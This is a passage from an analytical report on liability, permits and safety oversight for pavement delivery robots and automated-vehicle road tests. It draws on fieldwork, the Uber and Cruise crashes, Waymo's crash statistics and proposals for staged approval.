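She couldn't have claimed for the camera under the 1985 rules, which excluded property damage below €500. The new rules drop that threshold, which matters because most household accidents are small. They still exclude property used only for work, but she can claim for the camera if she takes it both on holiday and to an occasional paid job. The rule for data is stricter. She could claim for losing private photographs if recovering them costs money, but not for photographs she also uses for work.

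There is a larger gap for robots still in development. A manufacturer isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it neither put the robot on the market nor used it commercially. A delivery company that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the directive covers its working fleet. The directive probably doesn't cover a university prototype, and it may or may not cover a company prototype that makes only test runs. Someone hit by a prototype may therefore have to prove fault, even though prototypes are the least-tested robots.

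In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But product liability already covers the charger, so a pedestrian hit by a prototype would be a better argument for new rules.

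The new EU rules do not apply in Britain. Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987 follows the old EU rules and still lets a producer argue that the defect arose after it supplied the product.

### Entry onto private land

In English and American law, trespass protects the possession of land, so an occupier doesn't have to prove any damage. Sending a machine onto someone's land can be a trespass just as walking onto it can. Intention is harder to establish when the robot learns its own routes. If a policy learns to cross a lawn because it saves four seconds, nobody at the company chose that lawn, and American courts generally don't treat an accidental entry as trespass unless it was careless and did some harm. But once the occupier has complained, the company knows what its robot does and can hardly call the next crossing an accident. A map boundary that the policy can't override would keep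 the robot off the lawn.

Permission to enter is also limited to a purpose. Someone who orders dinner invites the robot up the garden path to deliver the food, but not to practise on the steps afterwards. In a block of flats, one resident's order doesn't obviously give the robot permission to use a corridor that belongs to all the residents.

Pavement robots mostly avoid these problems by staying off private land. Pelikan and colleagues found that Starship's robots always stopped at a public spot, either on the pavement or in a court shared by several houses. This protects the neighbours but makes the service harder for some customers to use. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) quote a customer with low vision who paced around her building because she didn't know which entrance the robot would come to.

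### How pedestrians make room for robots

A robot on the pavement takes up space that people were already using. Pelikan and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of video over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton to study how people dealt with this. They followed robots through whole deliveries, then analysed the recordings moment by moment. They conclude that people on the street "grant passage" to the robots through many small adjustments, most of which go unnoticed.

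Two pedestrians lined up single file and squeezed between a lamp post and the kerb. A restaurant worker unloading food pulled in his trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. A window cleaner stopped work and moved aside, but the robot slowed down instead of using the gap, so he told it to hurry up and gave it a small kick. He had already interrupted his work to let the robot through, but someone who saw only the kick might call it vandalism.

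*Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025) examines more of the same fieldwork. A robot steering around rubbish bags moved towards the shop fronts, where a person with a buggy had already pulled in to make room. The person had to stop completely, and blew out their cheeks in exasperation. Reeves and colleagues note that people in that setting would normally let the buggy go first. At the entrance to a shopping centre, a robot braked as one pedestrian crossed its path. A second pedestrian took this as an offer to go ahead and stepped forward, but the robot set off again towards them.

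Braking is meant to prevent collisions, but it can itself be dangerous. One robot with no visible obstacle in front of it stopped so hard that its back wheels left the ground, and the person walking behind almost tripped over it.

These adjustments are a burden even though each is tiny and nobody is hurt. If every trip makes 30 people lose two seconds each, a fleet making 200 trips a day takes three hours and 20 minutes of other people's time. Neither the customer nor the company compensates these people. A human courier also gets in the way, but he makes room for others as well. The burden is also uneven, since most people lose a second or two, while someone who can't step off the kerb may have to turn back.

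A robot's logs can easily obscure the people who can't step aside. Suppose a robot keeps going in 1,000 encounters. In 995 of them, the other person can move easily and does so 99% of the time. In the other five, the person can't move easily, and only one of the five gets out of the way. Overall, people give way in 98.6% of the encounters, so a policy that treats everyone alike learns that keeping going nearly always works. If later versions push ahead more assertively, more people will step aside, and the new data will seem to confirm the lesson. This is a prediction about any policy that learns from such encounters, not a finding about Starship, because Pelikan and colleagues didn't study how Starship trains its robots.

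Engineers could counter the effect by estimating how far each pedestrian deviated from their expected path and subtracting that from the robot's reward. A pedestrian stopping abruptly would then lower the robot's reward, even if the robot arrived on time.

### Blind pedestrians and wheelchair users

The English fieldwork provides little evidence about disabled pedestrians. It covered three days in two towns, and Reeves and colleagues point out that neither fieldworker has a physical, visual or hearing impairment. Bhat and Zhao collected more direct evidence in spring 2021, when they interviewed 17 legally blind adults in the United States about vacuum robots, delivery robots and drones. Thirteen had little or no sight and four had low vision. Bhat and Zhao recruited them through the National Federation of the Blind and interviewed each for 60 to 90 minutes.

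Six of the 17 had met delivery robots on pavements, and five of them felt confused and anxious. One man in San Francisco heard something between bursts of traffic noise, touched it with his cane and found a box that had been moving. He worried that his cane might miss the next one and he would trip. A woman with low vision walked into a robot when the sun was in her eyes. She feared that a robot would break her cane, not that it would injure her. The price of a new cane would be poor compensation for someone left stranded without one.

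Guide dogs were another worry, because trainers hadn't taught them what to do about robots. One participant had heard of a dog and a robot that met and neither moved aside. Another was uneasy because no one was beside the robot to ask whether it would stop. All the participants wanted robots to make a distinctive sound, and several wanted them to do more to avoid people. But the average rating for safety around delivery robots was 5.4 out of 7, which suggests participants were more uneasy than terrified. The study is too small to show how often blind people have trouble with robots, and everyone in it had used a vacuum robot, so they may have been more comfortable with the technology than most.

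The best-known case of a robot obstructing a wheelchair user happened in Pittsburgh in October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student, was crossing a wide road in her wheelchair when she found a Starship robot on the ramp she needed. The lights were changing, so she forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robot trial but later resumed it. Even the new EU directive wouldn't have helped her, because it covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not fright, delay or a blocked route.

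Robots also collide with people. In 2024, a Starship robot knocked down an Arizona State University employee, hurting her arm and back, according to a police record reported by 404 Media. Cases like these don't establish how common such harms are.

### Who can let robots onto the pavement

The owner of a campus, shopping centre or airport can admit robots and set the terms. Governments decide whether and on what terms robots can use public pavements, and their decisions have varied widely.

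A 2017 Florida law gives delivery robots the rights and duties of pedestrians on pavements and crossings. A robot must yield to human pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them. It must carry an identification number and the operator's contact details, and the operator must have at least $100,000 of liability insurance for its combined operations. For a fleet of 500 robots, that minimum is $200 per robot, and one serious injury could use up the full $100,000.

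The comparison with pedestrians has limits. A wheelchair user can ask a person standing on a ramp to move but may not be able to ask a robot, and companies can deploy robots in fleets. Florida's rules also focus on the machine and how it behaves, so a company doesn't need new permission when it replaces the robot's control policy, even if the robot then drives quite differently.

In San Francisco, by contrast, Norman Yee, a member of the Board of Supervisors, first proposed a complete ban, but in December 2017 the city adopted a permit scheme for testing. It allowed three robots per company and nine in the whole city, at no more than three miles an hour, on pavements at least six feet wide in certain industrial areas. A human operator had to stay within 30 feet. The scheme protected pedestrians well, partly because few people walked in those areas, but a robot trained only there would have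 learned little about crowded streets.

In Belgium, a minister can grant pilot projects temporary exemptions from the road code. Van der Schoor and colleagues complain that permission to test robots too often depends on individual decisions, which makes the process cumbersome and its outcome uncertain. Their complaint is fair from a developer's point of view, but general rules like Florida's remove an opportunity to review each project.

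The United Kingdom is trying to move from informal arrangements to trials with a legal basis. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) describes a campaign by the walking charity Living Streets, which says robots already operate in Leeds, Barnsley, Milton Keynes, Sunderland, Reading, Bristol and Cambridge. The charity says that no laws govern their use and that the government hasn't approved the existing trials. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in July that the robots operate in partnership with local authorities. Both accounts may be accurate, because a council's cooperation doesn't change national law. An act of 1835 still makes it an offence to drive a carriage on a footway, and a court might decide that a robot is a carriage.

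The government plans to use its Regulating for Growth Bill to make new trials possible. Local leaders would decide whether to hold one and how it should work, and Lightwood promised a detailed public consultation before any permanent rules.

| | Florida | San Francisco, 2017 | UK plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The state; cities can add safety rules | The city | Parliament enables trials; local leaders choose them |
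| Where robots can go | Pavements and crossings generally | Wide pavements in some industrial areas | Areas whose leaders agree to a trial |
| Number of robots | No statewide cap | Nine | Not yet settled |
| How long permission lasts | No end date | The length of a test permit | The length of the trial, then consultation |

### Living Streets and the operators

Living Streets wants an outright ban on delivery robots on pavements. It argues that pavements should be for people only and that robots are a dangerous obstacle, especially for disabled people and families with young children. It cites a YouGov poll in which 60% of respondents said delivery robots should not be on pavements, and about 80% thought they could cause problems for blind people and those with mobility difficulties. Living Streets gave neither the sample size nor the dates. If the sample was a typical national one of around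 2,000, chance alone wouldn't explain a 60% majority. The wording of the question is a bigger uncertainty, and many respondents have probably never encountered a delivery robot.

Deliveroo plans to start robot deliveries at Canary Wharf in London, using robots from Coco, before expanding to Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham. Its chief executive, Miki Kuusi, told critics that it is easy to think of objections in theory, but that on real streets the robots "blend in". People may well object less once they have seen a few robots. But the videos from Milton Keynes suggest that the robots blend in partly because pedestrians keep making room for them, so the absence of visible conflict is weak evidence that the robots don't burden anyone.

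A better argument for operators is that the service is useful. Robots can bring food and medicine to people who find it hard to go out, including some disabled people. Two of Bhat and Zhao's participants had used robot delivery, and one liked not having to tip. A robot that replaces a moped or a car may also make the road safer. These benefits are a reason to allow robots where there is enough space, but they don't justify blocking a ramp, since a robot can deliver a meal without waiting on one.

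Lightwood says that a key part of the UK trials will be understanding the effect on pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable. As well as counting collisions, observers would have to record who stopped, stepped into the road or turned back. They would also have to ask local disabled people whether they had begun to avoid the street, because the trial looks more successful when people who stay at home are missing from the data.

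### Registration, insurance and incident reports

In September 2025 the robotics organisation MassRobotics hosted a workshop in Boston on robots in public spaces, and it published the findings with two standards bodies and the Urban Robotics Foundation. The four organisations propose that each robot should be registered and visibly identified, that operators should report incidents in a standard form, and that rules should vary with the place, the time and the crowd density. A limited "black box" record would support the reports. Emergency workers should be able to identify a robot quickly and intervene. The findings also state that robots should adapt to bystanders, whereas in Milton Keynes bystanders adapted to the robots.

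For a learning robot, the black box should also record which version of the policy was in control, and the operator should keep a copy of that version. Otherwise, investigators could establish what the robot did but couldn't test whether it would do it again. Pedestrians should also be able to report blocked ramps and sudden stops, since an operator has little reason to report a ramp its robot blocked for 40 seconds.

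Insurance ensures there is money to pay a successful claim, but the victim still has to establish liability. A compensation fund can pay when nobody is liable or when nobody can identify the robot, as some countries' funds do for victims of uninsured drivers. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested both compulsory insurance and a fund for robots, and van der Schoor and colleagues support the combination. The new directive also allows member states to set up funds for victims who can't get compensation under it, preferably without public money.

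A levy of five cents on each of a million deliveries would put €50,000 into a compensation fund, enough for 100 claims of €500. The fund could pay for a broken cane within days, without an argument about defects. Operators with worse records should pay a higher levy, or careful companies would subsidise careless ones. The fund would still be poorly suited to obstruction, because a 30-second delay isn't worth claiming for, however often it happens. Limits on where robots can wait, and on how many can use a narrow street, would do more for the people robots delay.

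### What permission leaves open

A permit or a state law determines whether the robot may be on the pavement, and can also specify who must insure the robot and how fast it may go. It doesn't decide who pays for a broken bicycle or give the operator a right to enter a garden. In the United States, it also doesn't release the city from its duty under disability law to keep pavements accessible. Like approval from a residents' panel, a permit or law goes out of date as the robot learns.

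Approval can also turn shared space into space reserved for the operator. In Finland, supermarkets painted parking areas for delivery robots and put up signs forbidding bicycles there, as Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves describe in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*. These areas may be sensible because they keep waiting robots out of the way, but cyclists lose the use of them. On a largely private estate like Canary Wharf, the owner can make such choices for thousands of commuters who have no vote there.

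Discussions about pavement robots often leave out the people who have to share the pavement with them. MassRobotics lists participants from government, industry, health care, urban planning, standards organisations and measurement science, though the organisers invited comments from accessibility advocates and the public afterwards. The 40 participants in the Brussels project that van der Schoor and colleagues describe were civil servants (50%), people from industry (35%) and academics (15%). Nobody was there to represent disabled people or people pushing buggies, though some participants may belong to those groups. A panel of local residents would help, but it could leave out people who only work on the street. The window cleaner in the English video, for example, may live and vote in another town, but he has to make way for the robots every working day.

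## What road tests of automated vehicles show

Cities are still working out who may approve pavement robots, but companies have tested automated vehicles on public roads for more than fifteen years. These tests also expose people to risk who never volunteered, and a car can do far more damage than a 35 kg robot. Lawmakers have responded by giving developers duties that protect pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, but nobody asks these people for consent.

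### Protections in a Californian road test

California revised its rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires developers to test first under controlled conditions, such as a closed track, that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. Developers may test on public roads only after they have reasonably concluded that the vehicles are safe to drive there.

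The developer then needs a two-year permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It must submit a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV evaluates the argument and can consult outside experts. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that federal regulators have encouraged but never required companies to submit safety assessments, and that California's rules don't define "unreasonable risk".

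In California, developers must first test automated vehicles with a test driver behind the wheel, ready to take over immediately. Drivers need a clean recent driving record and training in how to recover from hazardous situations. After 50,000 miles, the developer can apply to test without a driver. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires another 50,000 miles before commercial service. For heavy trucks, each stage requires 500,000 miles.

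The permit for driverless tests also limits where and when the vehicles can drive. The developer must describe the vehicles' *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions they can handle. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, which is 50 times the insurance Florida requires of delivery robot operators.

Once testing begins, the developer must report collisions, hard braking, system failures that forced a test driver to take over, and driverless vehicles that got stuck in a traffic lane. Each vehicle must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision, and the developer must keep the data for three years. If a vehicle poses an imminent hazard, the DMV must immediately suspend, revoke or restrict the permit. In less urgent cases, the DMV can reduce the fleet's size, operating area or hours.

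A pedestrian benefits from this but has no say in it. Before driverless testing begins, the developer must send local authorities a list of the roads, dates, times and number of vehicles, but it doesn't need their agreement. It must also tell passengers what personal information it collects about them. The definition of personal information covers only passengers and the vehicle's owner or lessee, so a person outside the car gets no such notice when the car films them.

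The rules are also loose about software. Developers have to name the software version when they apply for a driverless test, but updating it isn't one of the seven kinds of change that need new approval. Those include testing in new areas, testing at new hours and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

### Federal crash reports and the UK's trial code

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required crash reports from named companies since 2021. It relaxed the requirements in a version that took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains the current rules for vehicles that drive themselves:

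- a company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- it has until the middle of the following month to report lesser damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or its vehicle did the striking;
- it doesn't have to report near misses.

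NHTSA's crash-reporting order has weaker rules for driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. Consumer Reports criticised the 2025 version for no longer requiring a report when a car using such a system needs towing but nobody is seriously hurt. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. In May 2026 it declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a pedestrian who falls while jumping out of the way wouldn't count if nothing hit her.

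Britain takes a lighter approach to tests with a safety driver. Its code of practice, which dates from 2015, isn't itself law. A developer needs no special permit if it has insurance and obeys ordinary vehicle and traffic law. A driver or operator must be ready at all times to take control, but can be outside the vehicle. The code also recommends that developers record data, prepare a safety case and talk to local authorities and the emergency services.

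Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal route for vehicles without a safety driver, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. The act also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information about an authorised vehicle, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government plans to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it moved the planned start of small driverless taxi and bus pilots forward to spring 2026. Taxi-like pilots need the consent of the local licensing authority, a veto that Californian cities lack.

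### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed her. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a car driving in autonomous mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reconstructed what the software did in the last seconds:

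| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Found that it could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

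The system detected the pedestrian in time to stop. The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles per hour, and firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in under 30 metres. But each time the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

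Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking and relied on the human operator to intervene. Millar and Heppner recount that Uber said it had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, this braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

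That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the only real backup. The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. They named her inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had not properly assessed the risks, rarely checked whether operators were paying attention, and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It is hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber did little to counter this. The investigators also criticised Arizona's weak oversight, since the state had not required developers to get approval for a safety plan.

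Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

The safety driver was the protection that failed most directly, but Uber had designed its system so that a single lapse by that driver could be fatal. The review for a permit like California's might have exposed this weakness if the reviewers had asked what would happen when the driver looked away.

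### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

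The DMV says Cruise's staff met with it the next day, showed footage that ended at the first stop, and didn't mention the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Lawyers the company later hired found that internet problems had probably disrupted the video and that staff who knew about the dragging had failed to point it out. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

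The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October, three weeks after the collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Incident reporting was the protection that failed in this case. Suspension worked once the DMV knew the facts, but until then other pedestrians were exposed to cars that might respond to a collision in the same way. A badly injured pedestrian cannot correct the company's account, so regulators need the raw sensor data soon after a serious crash, without relying on the company's summary. California can now demand 30 seconds of data from before a collision, but the worst error in this case came after the collision.

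### How many miles it takes

Deaths are rare even among human drivers, so it takes a very long distance to show that an automated vehicle causes fewer. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, that chance must be no more than 5%:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

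*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With that rate, the formula gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 580 million.

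By the same formula, driving California's minimum of 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles. Human drivers in four US cities had about four crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles. A vehicle could have such crashes more than ten times as often and still have a fair chance of completing the 50,000 miles without one. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the assurance.

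The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant. Counting miles driven on older software makes an improved version look more dangerous than it is and hides any fault introduced by an update.

### What the driverless record shows

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost the distance in RAND's calculation. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the total as 271 million miles without a human driver. In March, Waymo was adding more than four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026).

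The calculation for a fleet with no deaths no longer applies to Waymo, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In August 2026 a human driver in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Counting such a death against Waymo seems harsh, especially since the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. But leaving it out requires someone to judge fault, and the company has an interest in the answer. Waymo (2026) avoids this problem by comparing all crashes regardless of fault.

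Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give clearer evidence sooner. Waymo publishes its reductions in crashes compared with human drivers as both percentages and counts. Together, these imply roughly how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance and how many Waymo had.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 58 | 3 |
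| Any injury | 82% | 1,025 | 185 |
| Injured pedestrian | 93% | 94 | 6 or 7 |
| Injured cyclist | 86% | 65 | 9 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Although there were only three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval implies a reduction of at least 85% if the human benchmark is right. The benchmark is the main uncertainty, because Waymo helped construct it and human drivers don't report every minor crash.

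An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, supports the general result. It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may explain some of the variation.

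The study also shows that the crash data are hard to work with. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the researchers started with 736 crash reports and judged only 22% of the crashes likely to be police-reportable. Of those, 64 happened in autonomous mode. The researchers had to sort the crashes by their written descriptions, which will become impractical as fleets grow.

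Waymo's results are weak evidence about other roads or companies. Its cars have driven only on urban roads it had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Crash totals can also leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing.

Tesla, by contrast, lets its customers supervise systems that are still in development. Millar and Heppner argue that this amounts to testing on public roads, since Tesla long described these features as "beta" software, and that the drivers receive no formal training. California's testing permits don't cover such driver-assistance systems. In October 2026 a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a Californian motorway (Barmann, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode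 on I-80 In Vallejo*, 2026). Four months earlier, a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman standing inside (Associated Press, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). The Texas crash shows that bystanders can't protect themselves just by keeping off the road, though these two cases don't establish a crash rate or the causes of the crashes.

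### Whether the bargain was fair

Supporters of road testing can say that it improved safety. According to Waymo, its cars have prevented 87 crashes that would have injured pedestrians. Most of the people who benefit also took the risk, because the cars serve the cities where they learned to drive. In this respect, Waymo's tests were fairer than training robots in a poor district to serve a rich one.

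Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while tolerating the deaths that human drivers cause. Streetsblog USA agrees that Waymo vehicles are safer than human drivers but considers human driving much too low a standard. These views are compatible, because a city can welcome a safer car and still object that slower traffic and better crossings would have protected pedestrians without any experiment.

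The safety gain also doesn't justify every earlier test. Waymo built its record through its own programme. An Uber test vehicle killed Herzberg, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 without launching a driverless service. Other companies could learn from her death, but they already knew that human supervisors lose concentration and that emergency brakes save lives. It would therefore be wrong to treat her death as necessary for Waymo's safety record.

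Even if the benefits of road tests outweigh the risks, nobody asked the people exposed to those risks. Some people in Chandler, Arizona, objected by throwing rocks at Waymo's test vans and slashing a tyre. Erik O'Polka, a resident whom police had warned for trying to force vans off the road, told the *New York Times* in 2018 that he didn't want to be "their real-world mistake". His wife said that a van had nearly hit their ten-year-old son. The couple's objection was reasonable, but forcing a van off the road endangers other people who haven't consented either.

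San Francisco objected through official channels, with little more success. In August 2023 a state commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. City transport officials opposed the expansion, and the fire chief complained that driverless cars had repeatedly obstructed her crews. The Cruise collision happened less than eight weeks later. It shows why a local authority might want more than a right to be notified, though it doesn't prove that the city was right about the general level of risk.

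California's 2026 rules respond to the fire crews' complaint. Emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. That power covers only emergencies, so a council still can't keep test vehicles away from a school when parents object. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, have promised legal action against the rules. Workers have an additional interest because they may lose their jobs if a test succeeds, but they can organise in ways that scattered pedestrians can't.

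### Staged approval modelled on drug trials

In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, London and Danks argue that ordinary vehicle tests suit brakes but not systems that must identify what situation they are in. A regulator can specify how quickly a car must stop from 60 miles per hour, but it can't list every situation the car might meet in a city. London and Danks compare these systems to a new drug, which doctors use in varied patients before anyone fully understands when and why it works.

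One proposal is for regulators to approve an *ensemble*, which consists of the hardware, the software, and the assumptions about where the vehicle will work and what it will encounter there. A lorry that drives between an airport and a few depots is one ensemble. If the same lorry starts delivering to any address in the city, that is a different ensemble and needs a new evaluation. By the same logic, a delivery robot that moves from a university campus to a high street should count as a new system even if the machine is unchanged.

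Approval would then take place in three stages:

- In *early-phase testing*, the developer uses simulations and controlled sites to find out where the system fails.
- In *transitional testing*, it drives on real roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and moving on to harder ones.
- In *confirmatory testing*, it measures how reliable the system is in normal use. Trained engineers supervise at first and investigate every intervention.

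A dedicated regulator would decide when a system could move to the next stage. It could demand all the developer's data, keep trade secrets confidential, monitor vehicles after approval and require changes. London and Danks compare this regulator with the US Food and Drug Administration.

A record of two million miles without an accident is limited evidence that an automated vehicle is safe. Human drivers at the rate in the IIHS study would have had about eight police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a clean record would be impressive for ordinary crashes. However, the miles might all come from wide, dry roads with few pedestrians. A regulator needs to know how the vehicle copes with specific hazards, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, and a developer can test many of these on purpose.

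London and Danks admit that their comparison with drugs fails on consent, because confirmatory testing still exposes road users who have not agreed to it. They say their system "somewhat mitigates" the problem because the regulator could intervene on the public's behalf. That seems right, as long as the regulator is independent and gets accurate information. They acknowledge that the industry might capture the regulator, and the Cruise case shows how easily a company can leave a regulator uninformed.

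California has adopted much of this structure, including controlled tests, supervised tests, safety cases and targeted restrictions. The biggest difference is that London and Danks would re-evaluate safety after any change to the ensemble, including new code. That would be expensive for a company that updates its cars often. Matching the review to the change would be more practical. A new map label would need only an automatic check, while a new way of predicting pedestrians would go back to supervised testing.

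### From cars to small learning robots

Developers of small robots could easily adopt the early stages of road testing. A mock pavement costs much less than a test track, and because the robots move slowly, volunteers can play people with buggies or white canes. Minimum test distances are also manageable. California requires only 10,000 supervised miles from a low-speed vehicle before driverless testing, which ten delivery robots moving at walking pace for ten hours a day would cover in about a month.

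The safety driver is harder to replace on a small robot, which has no seat, so a person must walk beside it or supervise it remotely. Low speed helps, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres during a one-second lapse, while Uber's car covered almost 20. But on a narrow pavement, 1.5 metres may be the whole distance to the nearest person. A remote supervisor who watches several robots faces the same boredom as Vasquez, and must also follow more screens and a delayed picture. Developers should assume that the supervisor will sometimes miss a hazard, and make sure that the robot's brakes and bumper still work when that happens.

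Identification and traffic rules transfer less well from cars to pavement robots. A car has a number plate, and the police can issue a notice when it runs a red light. Many pavement robots carry no official plate, and pavements have no lanes and few formal rules about who goes first. A robot that cuts in front of a pedestrian may not have broken any rule an officer could cite, so a permit would have to define bad behaviour before anyone could be penalised for it.

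The threshold for reporting crashes needs to be lower for robots on pavements, because a system based on hospital visits and airbags would miss most of the harm that small robots do. California's monthly reports on cars stuck in traffic lanes are a better model for reporting robots that block a ramp or doorway.

Regulators also lack a safety benchmark for robots on pavements. Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because the police and insurers record car crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps similar records of how often couriers on foot bump into people. A company could report one injury per 100,000 deliveries, but regulators would have no good way to tell whether its robots were safer than the service they replaced.

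Frequent software changes create the hardest problem. Starship's robots cross roads about 125,000 times a day. If they all ran the same software and hurt nobody for a day, the company could be 95% confident that the risk of injury was below about 1 in 42,000 crossings. Showing that the risk was below 1 in a million would take 24 days without an injury. A company that released a new version every night would never gather that much evidence for any single version. It could combine results across versions, as Waymo's totals do, but a dangerous update might then hurt several people before it noticeably changed the average.

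Operators could reduce this risk by releasing each version to a few robots on quiet routes and keeping it there, unchanged, until they have enough results. This works when robots share a policy, but not when each robot learns on board, because their policies diverge and operators can't infer much about one robot from another's record. A robot that makes 200 trips a day would need 150 days without an injury to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 trips, and its policy would have changed by then.

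## What drone rules show

Drone law is the closest precedent for learning robots because it defines who has not consented. It sets how near a drone may fly, and how much evidence its operator must provide, according to whether such people are around. Road-test rules protect pedestrians mainly by supervising the developer, and the EU's AI Act leaves it unclear whether a passer-by "participates" in a robot test.

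### Becoming involved

Under EU Regulation 2019/947, someone is an *uninvolved person* if she isn't taking part in the drone operation or doesn't know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A person who has agreed but hasn't been briefed is therefore still uninvolved. Guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, generally treats people walking on a street as uninvolved.

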